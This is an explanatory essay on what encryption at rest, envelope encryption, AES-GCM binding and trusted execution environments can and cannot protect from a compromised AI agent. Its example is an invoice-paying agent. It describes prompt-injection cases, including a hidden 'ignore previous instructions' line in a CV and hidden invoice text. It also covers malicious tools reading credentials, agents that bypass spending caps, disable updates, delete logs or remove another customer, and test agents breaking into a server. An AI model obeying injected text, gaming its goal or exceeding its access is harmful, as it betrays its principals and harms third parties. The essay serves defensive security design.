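# What encryption at rest and trusted execution environments can and cannot protect from a compromised AI agent

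## What a compromised agent is, and where it can stand in relation to a secret

Encryption at rest and trusted execution environments are widely used to keep data from people and programs that should not have it. Encryption at rest stores data as ciphertext on a disk, in a database or in a backup, so a thief who takes the storage without the key cannot read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer. The machine's other software should not be able to read or alter the code and data inside it. Engineers designed both to protect against intruders, such as someone who steals a laptop or a cloud company employee who looks into a customer's memory.

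An AI agent that goes wrong doesn't fit that picture well. Its owner installed it on purpose and gave it access to mailboxes, files and accounts, and it may need the protected data for its ordinary work. It puts secrets at risk. A secret is a value that grants access or must stay confidential, such as a password, a private key or an API token (a string that one program sends to another to show that it may use the other's functions). How much encryption or a TEE helps depends on where the agent runs and what it can reach from there.

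### What an AI agent is

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years, and Willison once gathered 211 definitions of it from Twitter users. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) says that an agent built on a large language model (LLM) "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer.

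*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes one turn of an agent's loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text gathered so far, and outputs a structured request that names an operation, such as sending an email or transferring funds, and its details. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that an incoming message or a timer can start the process, so no person has to.

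The model produces text and the surrounding software acts on it, so the model itself never accesses the bank or the mailbox directly. An agent is the model and this software together. The software can hold a secret that never appears in the model's context. But a secret can also enter the context by accident, since tool results and other intermediate messages may contain sensitive data.

An agent's model chooses each tool call as it runs, based on whatever its context contains, and some of that text comes from strangers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) contrasts this with a conventional online service, where the programmer's code fixes the behaviour and stays separate from the data it processes.

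To act on outside services, an agent needs credentials, which are secrets that prove to a service that the caller may do something. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists API keys, access tokens, one-time passwords that arrive by email, and the session tokens that keep a user logged in. Some of these expire quickly and others last as long as the agent does. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, observes that agents usually inherit whatever credentials are already in a developer's environment, and that these are bearer secrets, meaning that whoever holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used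 OAuth, a protocol that can limit what a token permits and how long it lasts.

### Three routes to compromise

A compromised agent is one whose actions no longer serve its principal, the person or organisation it works for. The compromise can come from the text the agent reads, its software, or the model's own conduct.

The text route is called prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate does it without access to the recruiter's system.

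The comparison with SQL injection in the article's title explains why the problem persists. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written website runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the input as a command. A language model has nowhere to put such a barrier because it receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can make attacks succeed less often by marking the untrusted part or training the model to give priority to its real instructions. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability entirely and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into using its privileges.

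Payment agents can be compromised too. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed policies set by the user to lift spending caps. The tests don't measure how often thefts happen in practice.

Malicious code is a more direct threat because it does not have to persuade the model of anything. Users add tools to their agents from public platforms. As *MalTool* (2026) points out, a malicious tool inherits the agent's access to the file system, where credentials are often stored, commonly in a plain configuration file named .env. The tool can read that file even if the model does nothing wrong.

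The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's access, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent at work, so the organisation notices late.

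The remaining route to compromise needs no attacker. The same guidance describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they cause reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal as literally stated but by a means its principal would have refused. On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real incident in which a booking agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate adds that an agent's ability to exploit weaknesses in security controls raises the risk of such actions. Many agents are kept from reaching a secret by security controls.

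These causes call for different remedies in the agent itself, but they make no difference to encryption and trusted hardware. A service that decrypts data for authorised callers checks the caller's credential, which is equally valid whether the request began with a hidden line in an email, a bad software package or the model's own shortcut. What the agent can access does matter, and at first this depends a little on the cause. Malicious code can read whatever memory and files its process can read, while an injected instruction works only through the tools the model can call. If the agent has a tool for running commands, most of that difference disappears. David C therefore sensibly advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has, and to ask what the worst outcome would be.

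### The states of data, and who counts as an attacker

Security engineers distinguish three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use while a program processes it. These definitions follow *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes TEEs. The paper notes that encryption is already common for storage and networks. Data in use is harder to protect because a program ordinarily needs the unencrypted values to compute with them. Some cryptographic methods avoid this, but Forough and colleagues report that they slow computation by two to four orders of magnitude, which is far too slow for interactive work with large models.

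A secret can pass through all three states within a second, as a program loads it from a database, works with it in memory and sends it over the network. Protection in one state does not carry over to the next, so encrypting a database does not protect a password once a program has loaded and decrypted it.

Whether a protection is good enough also depends on the threat model, which states whom the defender expects to face, what those attackers can already do, and which attacks the defender leaves aside. In the consortium's threat model for TEEs, for example, the unauthorised parties are the other applications on the machine, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the administrators and even the machine's owner. The model covers software attacks and simple physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the wires between processor and memory. It excludes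 invasive attacks on the chip itself and attacks that only make the system unavailable.

Everyone on that list of unauthorised parties is outside the protected program. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) is explicit on the point: the technology addresses threats external to the workload and does not protect against vulnerabilities within the TEE's boundary. Ganesan's threat model has a different shape. It belongs to a proposed background program that would keep agents' keys in the machine's secure hardware and sign requests for them. The model includes an attacker who controls the text that the agent reads, and malicious code that runs with the same user rights as the agent. It excludes an attacker with administrator rights on the developer's machine. So the TEE's designers planned for a hostile administrator and left the hostile program aside,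 and for a laptop Ganesan does the reverse. Both are reasonable choices, but a buyer who reads only the word "secure" will not notice that they are different ones. (Forough and colleagues use a finer division, with four classes of adversary.)

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent runs on one of the company's servers and watches a mailbox. When an invoice arrives, the agent checks it against the list of open orders and, if it matches, has a payment request sent to the company's payment provider. The provider accepts the request because it includes a payment token, which is a bearer secret. The company stores the token encrypted in a database, and some part of the system decrypts it whenever a payment is due.

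An invoice arrives with a paragraph in white text on a white background, which the model reads although a human would miss it. The attacker who wrote it might want a single payment to a false account, or might want the token itself, to make payments later from another machine.

Similar emails are already in circulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found an invoice email containing hidden text addressed to an AI assistant, which called for a fake action to change a vendor's payment details.

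### Three positions

What the attacker gets depends on where the agent stands in relation to the token. There are three positions to consider.

An agent is *inside* when it runs in the same process or TEE as the secret in plain form. (A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps apart from other programs' memory.) The company's agent is inside if its program receives the decrypted token and attaches it to the payment request. No boundary separates the agent's code from the token, so malicious code in the agent can copy it immediately. An injected instruction can also make the agent copy it if the token is in the model's context or a tool can read it.

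An agent is *outside* when it is an ordinary client of the program that holds the secret, or another process on the same machine. Suppose a separate payment program keeps the token, and the agent only sends it messages such as "pay invoice 1047". The agent can request anything the payment program grants its clients. It can also read any file its user account can read, so the separation gives little protection if both programs run under one account and the token is in a .env file that account can read.

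The third position is *host administrator*. The host is the machine outside any TEE, including its hypervisor, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware) and its operator. An agent might have this much power because its job is to maintain the server. The Australian guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent with broad write access for installing security patches. An insider asks it to patch all devices and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. An agent could also start with limited rights and gain more through a flaw in the operating system.

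On an ordinary server, the host administrator has all the access that the other two positions have, because whoever controls the operating system can read every file and the memory of every process. The consortium's 2022 paper states the general rule that security is only as strong as the layers beneath it. TEEs are designed to be an exception to this rule, with the processor keeping one area of memory off-limits to the software that runs the rest of the machine.

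An agent with administrator rights may be inside or outside a TEE, depending on which system it administers. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. An agent with full administrator rights in that operating system is inside the TEE. It is a host administrator only if it controls the machine that runs the virtual machine.

An agent's position also depends on which secret is being considered. The invoice agent may be outside with respect to the payment token but inside with respect to the API key it uses to call its language model. The position can change while the agent runs, so a designer who relies on the agent being outside must ensure that it stays there.

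We can judge each protection by which of these positions it defends against and what it stops an attacker there from doing. Copying a secret and using it are different harms, and a protection can completely prevent the first without preventing the second. If the attacker copies the payment token, they can keep making payments after the company shuts down the agent, until the provider cancels the token. If the agent can only ask another program to use the token, the attacker can no longer make payments once the company cuts the agent off, but the false invoice may already have been paid.

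## How encryption of stored secrets works, and which attackers it stops

The company with the invoice agent keeps its payment token encrypted in a database. A program needs the decryption key to use the token, so the company has to store that key somewhere too. If the key is in a file on the same disk as the database, a thief who takes the disk gets both. The company could encrypt the key with a second key, but then it would have to store the second key somewhere. Large systems usually keep one key in a separate service, which uses it to protect all the others.

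### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption is the practice of encrypting one key with another. A *data key* encrypts the record itself, and a *key-encryption key* encrypts the data key, which engineers call wrapping it. A key management service holds the key-encryption key and encrypts or decrypts for callers whom it has authorised. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the procedure for storing a record:

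1. The application generates a random data key on its own machine.
2. It encrypts the record with the data key.
3. It sends the data key to the key management service, which wraps it and returns the wrapped version.
4. The application stores the encrypted record and the wrapped data key together.

The application should then erase the plain data key from its memory. To read the record later, it fetches the encrypted record and the wrapped data key, sends the wrapped key to the service, receives the plain data key back and decrypts the record locally. The key-encryption key never leaves the service, so a thief who copies the database can't decrypt the wrapped keys or the records.

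The application could instead send the whole record to the service for encryption. Alibaba Cloud, whose service generates the data key, explains that this would add network delay and send sensitive data off the machine. Google's service also accepts at most 64 KiB per request. A payment token is far smaller, so the company could have the service encrypt it directly, without a data key.

One key-encryption key can protect many data keys. Google Cloud recommends a new data key for every write and warns against using one data key for two users' data. This arrangement makes the key-encryption key easy to replace, because the service can unwrap each data key and wrap it again under the new key without changing the records. HashiCorp's *Protect data at rest* describes this process for Microsoft's SQL Server database, with the key-encryption key in HashiCorp's Vault.

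The key-encryption key needs protection too. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, last updated in April 2026, a master key for each location encrypts the software-protected key-encryption keys, a second master key encrypts that one, and a root key protects the second. Each of the service's servers fetches a copy of its location's master key when it starts. However long the chain of keys is, a running machine must have a usable key for anyone to decrypt the data.

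### Authenticated encryption with AES-GCM

Google Cloud recommends encrypting the data with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), using a 256-bit key in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM). AES by itself only encrypts a 16-byte block under a key. GCM applies AES to longer data and allows changes to the encrypted result to be detected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized GCM in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007).

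Seen from outside, the method has two functions:

```
Encrypt(K, N, P, A)    = (C, T)
Decrypt(K, N, C, T, A) = P  or  FAIL
```

K is the key, P is the plaintext and C is the ciphertext. N is the nonce, a value the application uses only once with a given key. A is the associated data, which the method protects against changes but does not encrypt. T is the authentication tag, a short checksum that only someone with the key can compute. The application stores N, C and T together, since none needs to be secret.

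With the usual 96-bit nonce and 128-bit tag, encryption works as follows, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and ‖ joins two strings. The number after ‖ is a 32-bit counter.

```
H   = AES_K(0)
C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ i+1)      for each block i = 1, 2, 3, …
S   = X_1·H^m ⊕ X_2·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ X_m·H
T   = S ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ 1)
```

The second line encrypts the data. AES turns the nonce and a rising counter into a stream of bits that looks random, and the function combines this stream with the plaintext by exclusive-or (XOR). If the last block is shorter than 16 bytes, it uses only as much of the stream as it needs. The remaining lines compute the tag. The blocks X_1 to X_m contain the associated data, then the ciphertext, then the lengths of both, and the multiplication is in a finite field of 2^128 elements. Changing any bit of A or C therefore changes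 S, apart from a negligible chance of a collision. Decryption recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the function returns FAIL and no plaintext. Otherwise, it XORs the ciphertext with the same stream to recover the plaintext.

Suppose the company encrypted its suppliers' bank account numbers using only the second line, with no tag. An attacker who can write to the database knows one supplier's account number from an old invoice. He computes the exclusive-or of that number and his own account number, then replaces the stored ciphertext with its exclusive-or with the result. The ciphertext now decrypts to his account number, and he did this without the key. With a tag, decrypting the altered ciphertext gives FAIL.

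These protections depend on never using the same nonce twice with the same key. If an application encrypts two records with the same key and nonce, the streams are identical, and the exclusive-or of the two ciphertexts equals the exclusive-or of the two plaintexts. Dworkin says an attacker can then probably work out H and use it to forge valid tags. Under the standard, the uniqueness of nonces is almost as important as the secrecy of the key, and an application that picks its nonces at random may perform at most 2^32 encryptions, about 4.3 billion, under one key. Following Google's advice to use a new data key for every write removes most of this risk, because each data key then encrypts only once.

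Short tags are easier to guess. A random guess at a t-bit tag succeeds with probability 1/2^t, and Dworkin describes an attack on GCM that raises this to about n/2^t for a message of n blocks. The 2007 standard still permits 32-bit and 64-bit tags in special cases. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced that the revised standard will drop all tags under 96 bits, though in June 2026 NIST had not yet written a draft.

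A matching authentication tag is strong evidence that someone with the key encrypted exactly this data, but it is no evidence that the ciphertext is in the right database row or that the person requesting it is authorized to have it. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) places access decisions and protection against replayed data outside the method's scope, so the surrounding application has to handle them.

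### Three places to encrypt

The same cipher can run in the disk system, the database or the application. Where it runs determines when the plaintext appears and who can read it. In *Threat-model encrypted data*, Copes suggests that before claiming data is encrypted, people should ask who has the key and whom the encryption should keep out.

Full-disk encryption works below the file system. Once the disk is unlocked at startup, the operating system decrypts each block as it reads it. Any process, including an attacker's, can then read plaintext from the files it has permission to open. Willison writes in *Encryption At Rest* that this encryption protects against physical access to a powered-down disk "and little else". Wesemann (2015) similarly observed in *Encryption of "data at rest" in servers* that it helps when someone steals the server, but not much when an intruder comes in over the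 network with administrator rights.

In database-level encryption, the database server encrypts its own files and decrypts the data as it loads it into memory. In SQL Server this is called transparent data encryption, because applications can send the same queries as before. A process that opens the database files directly finds ciphertext, but anyone who can log in and run a query gets plaintext, and that normally includes the database administrator. Storing the key-encryption key in Vault doesn't change what a query returns. Willis, writing for a company that sells an alternative, lists database and system administrators, hypervisor hosts and cloud providers among those who can still reach the plaintext under designs like this. His employer has an interest in the argument, but it follows from the server holding decrypted data in memory.

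An application can also encrypt chosen fields before it sends them to the database. The database then stores the ciphertext but not the key, and the plaintext exists only in the application's memory. However, the database can no longer search or sort those fields in the usual way.

The table shows what each party obtains, assuming that the key is not on the stolen disk or in the leaked backup.

| Who has access | Full-disk encryption | Database-level encryption | Application-level encryption |
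|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a powered-off disk | Ciphertext | Ciphertext of the database; other files in plaintext | Ciphertext of the chosen fields; the rest in plaintext |
| Holder of a leaked backup | Plaintext, unless the backup program encrypts its copy | Ciphertext if the backup copies the database's files; plaintext if it exports rows by query | Ciphertext of the chosen fields; the rest in plaintext |
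| Database administrator | Plaintext | Plaintext | Ciphertext of the chosen fields |
| Another process under the application's user account | Plaintext of any file the account may read | Plaintext, if it finds the application's database password | Plaintext, if it finds the key or the application's credential for the key management service |
| The application itself | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |

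A backup program on a running server reads files through the operating system, which decrypts them, so its copy of an encrypted disk is in plaintext. A database administrator in a forum discussion of *Encryption at rest* complained about backup products that require unencrypted input so they can compress and encrypt it themselves. His team encrypts its backups before sending copies to several places, so it doesn't have to trust any of those places.

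By default, Google Cloud encrypts everything its customers store, and the storage service decrypts it for any reader with permission. If a customer makes a folder public by mistake, strangers can read its contents unencrypted. A key that the customer controls can add a second check. AWS explains that in its cloud, a user then needs permission to use the key as well as permission for the service that stores the data.

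Of the three, only application-level encryption keeps the database administrator from reading the chosen fields. The administrator can still write to the database, though, and in many systems that was enough to get around this protection.

### Copying a ciphertext into another row

Scott Arciszewski, a security engineer who used to work on cryptography in Amazon's cloud division, describes the problem in *Encryption at rest*. Alice and Bob use the same health insurer, and Bob is also its database administrator. The web application encrypts medical records before storing them, so Bob sees only random-looking bytes in the database. He can still read his own record by logging in to the application as a customer.

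Suppose Bob can write to the database but doesn't have the encryption key. He copies Alice's encrypted record over his own, logs in as himself and opens his record. The application decrypts the ciphertext in Bob's row and shows him Alice's medical history. The application is a confused deputy, a term David C applied to language models, because Bob gets it to use the key on his behalf.

The tag does not reveal that a ciphertext has been moved to another row if it was encrypted without associated data. Suppose the insurer encrypted Alice's record this way and stored the nonce N, ciphertext C and tag T in row 17. Bob moves all three unchanged to row 42, which is his own record. When the application computes Decrypt(K, N, C, T, *nothing*), the tag matches and the function returns Alice's plaintext. Giving each customer a separate data key doesn't prevent this if one key-encryption key wraps both,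 since Bob can also copy Alice's wrapped data key. The key management service will unwrap it because the request comes from the application, which is allowed to unwrap both keys.

To prevent this, the application uses the record's identity as associated data. When it stores Alice's record, it computes Encrypt(K, N, P, *"record 17"*). When Bob opens his own record, it computes Decrypt(K, N, C, T, *"record 42"*). The tag depends on the associated data, so the new tag differs from the stored one and decryption returns FAIL. Bob cannot compute a valid tag for record 42 without the key.

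This works only if the application takes the identity from the customer's login or from the row it asked for. The storage layout in *Protecting secrets*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, keeps the associated data next to the ciphertext. This is enough to detect accidental damage, but if the insurer's application trusted the stored copy, Bob could copy "record 17" into his row as well. The identity must also be precise enough to distinguish fields within a record. Google recommends binding each database cell to both its row and its column in the documentation for its encryption library, Tink. If the insurer bound only the customer's number, an attacker could still swap two fields within one customer's record.

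An attacker can also use swapping to steal money without reading any secrets. If the invoice company encrypts each supplier's bank details, a dishonest supplier with write access to the database could copy his own encrypted details into a larger supplier's row. The next payment to the larger supplier would then go to him, even though every tag in the database is valid. Binding the details to the supplier's row stops this too.

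*Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, by Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, found the same weakness in password managers that millions of people use. The paper examined Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane on the assumption that the company's server is fully malicious, which gives it Bob's powers over the stored data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team developed 27 attack scenarios. Eleven of the successful attacks, including field swapping, exploited the way the products encrypt individual items, and one of the eleven also worked against 1Password. CyberInsider explains that many managers encrypt each field separately to make syncing efficient, but this lets the server move fields between entries. LastPass also encrypted vault items with no integrity protection. The results show what a compromised server could do and are not evidence of thefts. heise online's *Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Based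 Password Managers* notes that the attacks require complete control of the server, that one manufacturer rates the risk as medium to low, and that the makers had apparently fixed many of the flaws long before.

The fix adds work, which may be why so many developers left it out. Arciszewski points out that the application must know a record's number before encrypting the record, but many databases assign the number only when they save the record. An application can avoid this problem by generating its own random identifiers. It must also decrypt and re-encrypt a record whenever the identifier changes, such as when two customer accounts merge.

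Bob also has attacks that binding does not stop. He can put an older ciphertext of record 17 back into row 17, where its tag is still valid, and the application can detect the change only if it has some memory that he cannot reset. He can delete records. And if the login table sits in the same database with no protection of its own, he can replace Alice's password hash with the hash of a password he knows and log in as Alice. The application will then decrypt record 17 for him, because both the identity and the tag match.

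### Lost disks, lost backups and destroyed keys

Encryption at rest does its original job very well, which is to protect data on storage that leaves its owner's control, such as an old server that a company sells or a box of tapes that a courier loses. HashiCorp describes a major bank that lost an unencrypted backup tape with customers' social security numbers and bank account details. If the bank had encrypted the tape and kept the key elsewhere, whoever found the tape could not have read the data. With a random 256-bit key and a sound cipher, there are too many possible keys to search, however long the finder keeps the tape.

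Companies can also use this property to delete data. A large company may have copies of one record in several databases, in backups and on tapes in a warehouse, and finding and overwriting all of them is slow and uncertain. If every copy is encrypted, the company can destroy the key instead, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. With envelope encryption, the company only has to destroy the key-encryption key, because nobody can then unwrap the data keys. Google's customers can destroy individual versions of their keys.

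The arrangement of keys limits what a company can delete. Destroying a key-encryption key erases all the data under it, so an insurer that wants to erase only Alice's data needs a separate key-encryption key for her. Deleting her wrapped data key from the live database isn't enough, because old backups also contain it. When a company replaces a key in Google's file storage service, the new version encrypts only newly created files, so the company must destroy every version that protects the data it wants to erase.

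Destroying a key also requires destroying its copies. Google Cloud backs up its customers' key material to prevent accidental loss. It keeps a history of changes and hourly snapshots for four days each, and copies a full backup to disk and archival storage every day. These backups are encrypted, but a customer who destroys a key still relies on Google to delete the copies.

Destroying the key also doesn't protect plaintext that has already leaked. A copied payment token, for example, works until the provider cancels it. UT Austin therefore tells students to first revoke a leaked credential with its issuer, then look for any remaining copies.

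### The condition behind these protections

Encryption at rest stops an attacker only if he has neither the key nor access to a service that will use the key for him. It therefore stops a thief who has only a stolen disk. It often doesn't stop an intruder on a running server, because the application must be able to decrypt its data without a person present, and whatever lets it do so is on the machine.

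The UT Austin slides describe SOPS, a tool that lets developers keep encrypted passwords and tokens in their shared code repository. SOPS encrypts the values with a random data key, then uses a program called age to encrypt that key for named recipients, each of whom has a private key on their own computer. This is envelope encryption without a central service. Someone who copies only the repository can't decrypt the secrets. But a program running under the developer's own account can read the private key, even if the file's permissions restrict it to its owner. The slides include a script that checks which folder a request comes from before it decrypts, and they describe the check as "a guardrail, not a boundary against code that can read the age key".

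A key management service improves on this by keeping the key-encryption key off the developer's machine, where a program could copy it. But the application still needs a credential to call the service, and a program that steals the credential can use it to get every data key the application is allowed to unwrap. A program that is part of the application, as an agent may be, can do the same without stealing the credential.

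## What a compromised agent can do once the system decrypts for it

Suppose the invoice company moves its payment token into a vault, a service that stores encrypted secrets and returns them to authorised programs. The agent's program fetches the token whenever it pays a supplier, so the agent is inside the boundary. Between the vault and the payment provider, the token appears unencrypted in several places, and different people and programs can read it in each.

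### The token's path from the vault to the provider

The agent's program first has to prove its identity to the vault. It may present a credential stored in a file, or a temporary one that the cloud platform issues to the machine. Any process running under the same user account can read the file, and on many cloud machines any process can request the temporary credential. Anyone who obtains either credential can use it to request the token from the vault while it remains valid.

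The vault checks the credential, decrypts the token and sends it over an encrypted connection. An eavesdropper sees only ciphertext, but anyone who controls the vault can read the token. The vault's log records which identity made the request and when, but not whether the request began with a real invoice or with a hidden paragraph in a false one.

Some programs write the decrypted token to a file. Any process running as the same user, including the agent, can read that file, as with the private key in UT Austin's slides. Copies can survive in editor backups, logs and container images (the packaged file systems from which many servers start). If the program crashes before it deletes the file, the plaintext stays on the disk.

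A key can be passed to a program in an environment variable instead of the file. This is a named value that the program receives when it starts, and it disappears from memory when the program and its child processes end. However, child processes normally inherit it, including any command the agent runs. The slides therefore recommend a separate encrypted file for each service, so that a PDF converter, for example, receives only the key it needs.

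An intruder can sometimes read these values without an account on the machine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes how one agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its environment, including production credentials. Another dataset made a server return a fragment of its memory.

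A program must hold the token in memory to use it. All code in that process can read it there, including every library and plug-in the program has loaded, and so can the host administrator. Other processes under the same user account often can too, depending on the operating system's settings.

The token may also end up in the language model's context, although the model doesn't need it there. Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, describes a common accident in which a developer asks an agent to connect a program to some service and the agent opens the .env file to find the key's name. The file also contains the key's value, which the model may copy into a configuration file or a test. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the value.

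Docker cites figures from the security company GitGuardian, which found about 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Secrets leaked in AI-assisted code at roughly twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. This doesn't show that AI tools caused the difference, since people who rely on them may also have less practice handling secrets.

Finally, the program sends the token to the payment provider in an encrypted request. The provider can read it, and so can any proxy that decrypts the company's traffic on the way. If the agent can choose the address, it can send the token to an attacker's server, also over an encrypted connection. Any of these programs may also write the whole request to a log. A token that was in memory for only a second can then stay in the log for years, where support staff and backup programs can read it. UT Austin tells students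 to search agent transcripts as well as logs after a leak.

### Why a stronger cipher makes no difference

The vault's encryption protects the token only until the vault answers the agent's request. The argument that follows from this applies to any agent with access to a stored secret:

1. The agent must use the secret to do its work.
2. The system therefore decrypts the secret for the agent's identity.
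3. Whoever steers the agent acts under that identity.
4. So whoever steers the agent can get the secret, however strong the cipher is.

A small calculation shows how little the cipher contributes. Let p be the chance that an attacker breaks the cipher, and q the chance that he steers the agent. If the two are independent, his chance of getting the token one way or the other is:

```
p + q − pq
```

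An attacker who can try 2^80 keys has a 2^−48 chance, about one in 280 trillion, of finding a particular 128-bit key. With a 256-bit key, the chance falls to 2^−176. If q is 1%, for illustration, the total is 1% with either key, to more than ten decimal places. The company can reduce the total only by making the agent harder to steer or by finding a design in which one of the premises is false.

Some designs let the agent work without handling the secret. The invoice agent needs a payment to happen, but another program can attach the token. In Docker's sandbox, the agent holds a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential as each request leaves. Credential brokers work on the same principle, and security chips with non-exportable keys do something similar for private keys. Docker says a fully compromised sandbox contains no real secret to steal, and customers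 can check part of this claim by printing the variable from inside the sandbox.

These designs only partly weaken the conclusion. Docker's proxy adds the credential to any request to an approved service, including a malicious one. An attacker can't copy the secret, but can use it for as long as they control the agent. Placeholders also don't work for every kind of secret. If a company asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, the model has to read the contract.

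Many systems decrypt for a much broader identity than the agent's. *Whispering Secrets Loudly* (Tene and Weizman, 2025) describes an example from Claude's desktop application. Users can install extensions that connect Claude to services such as GitHub and Slack, and these extensions need API keys. The application originally stored the keys in plaintext, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, then began to encrypt them through the operating system's credential store.

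On 25 July 2025, Tene and Weizman of the security company Cyata reported that any extension could still obtain the secrets of all the others, on both Windows and macOS. Nothing tied an encrypted secret to the extension that had stored it, so Claude would decrypt it for any extension that presented it. The operating system allowed this because Claude was entitled to decrypt all of these secrets. Bob used the same weakness when he copied Alice's medical record into his own row.

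Claude could prevent this exchange by using the extension's identity as associated data, as long as it determines that identity itself. The extensions would still not be completely isolated. Tene and Weizman advise users to treat each one as a program with full access to the machine, and such a program may be able to read another extension's memory after decryption. They call the encryption real progress because the keys are no longer stored on the disk in plaintext. In their post, they demonstrate a weakness but report no thefts.

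A system can also wait for a person's approval before it decrypts anything. An attacker who steers the agent then has to deceive that person too, but the agent can no longer pay invoices overnight when nobody is there to approve the decryption.

Whether an attacker can act under the agent's full identity depends on how he steers it. Unlike malicious code, an injected instruction can act only through the model's tools, and the model may not follow it. But the attacker loses very little when an attempt fails. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

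### The confused deputy

The invoice agent can cause a loss without leaking anything. It can pay a false invoice with a valid token, and the provider will see an ordinary payment. Security researchers have called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" since Norm Hardy named it in 1988.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who knew the billing file's name gave it as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

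The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because a customer might have a legitimate reason to write to the system directory, and the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen logical operators.

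Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. The customer could not supply one for the billing file because he didn't have one, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

The invoice agent has the same problem as the compiler, because the company supplies the authority to pay and the invoice supplies the account number. With capabilities, the company's ordering system could issue a separate reference for each order, permitting one payment, up to the agreed price, to the supplier's registered account. The agent would pass this reference to the payment program instead of an account number, so a hidden paragraph could not redirect the money. The paragraph might still cause the agent to pay for goods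 that never arrived, because the agent holds valid references for every open order.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted data not influence trusted actions. If one model both reads the invoices and decides on the payments, any text in its context can affect any tool call, so it is hard to see how the agent could meet that requirement. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will produce confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

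### Theft that outlasts the intrusion

Overwriting the billing file was misuse in place, because the customer could do it only through the compiler. An attacker who steals a secret no longer needs the program that held it. In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the application silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key.

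He used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR believes he did not access any sensitive information. Staff were used to heavy usage and frequent error messages from large experiments, and METR could not set a spending limit on that key at the time. Encrypting the server's disk would not have stopped the theft, because the agent needed a usable copy of the key for its normal work.

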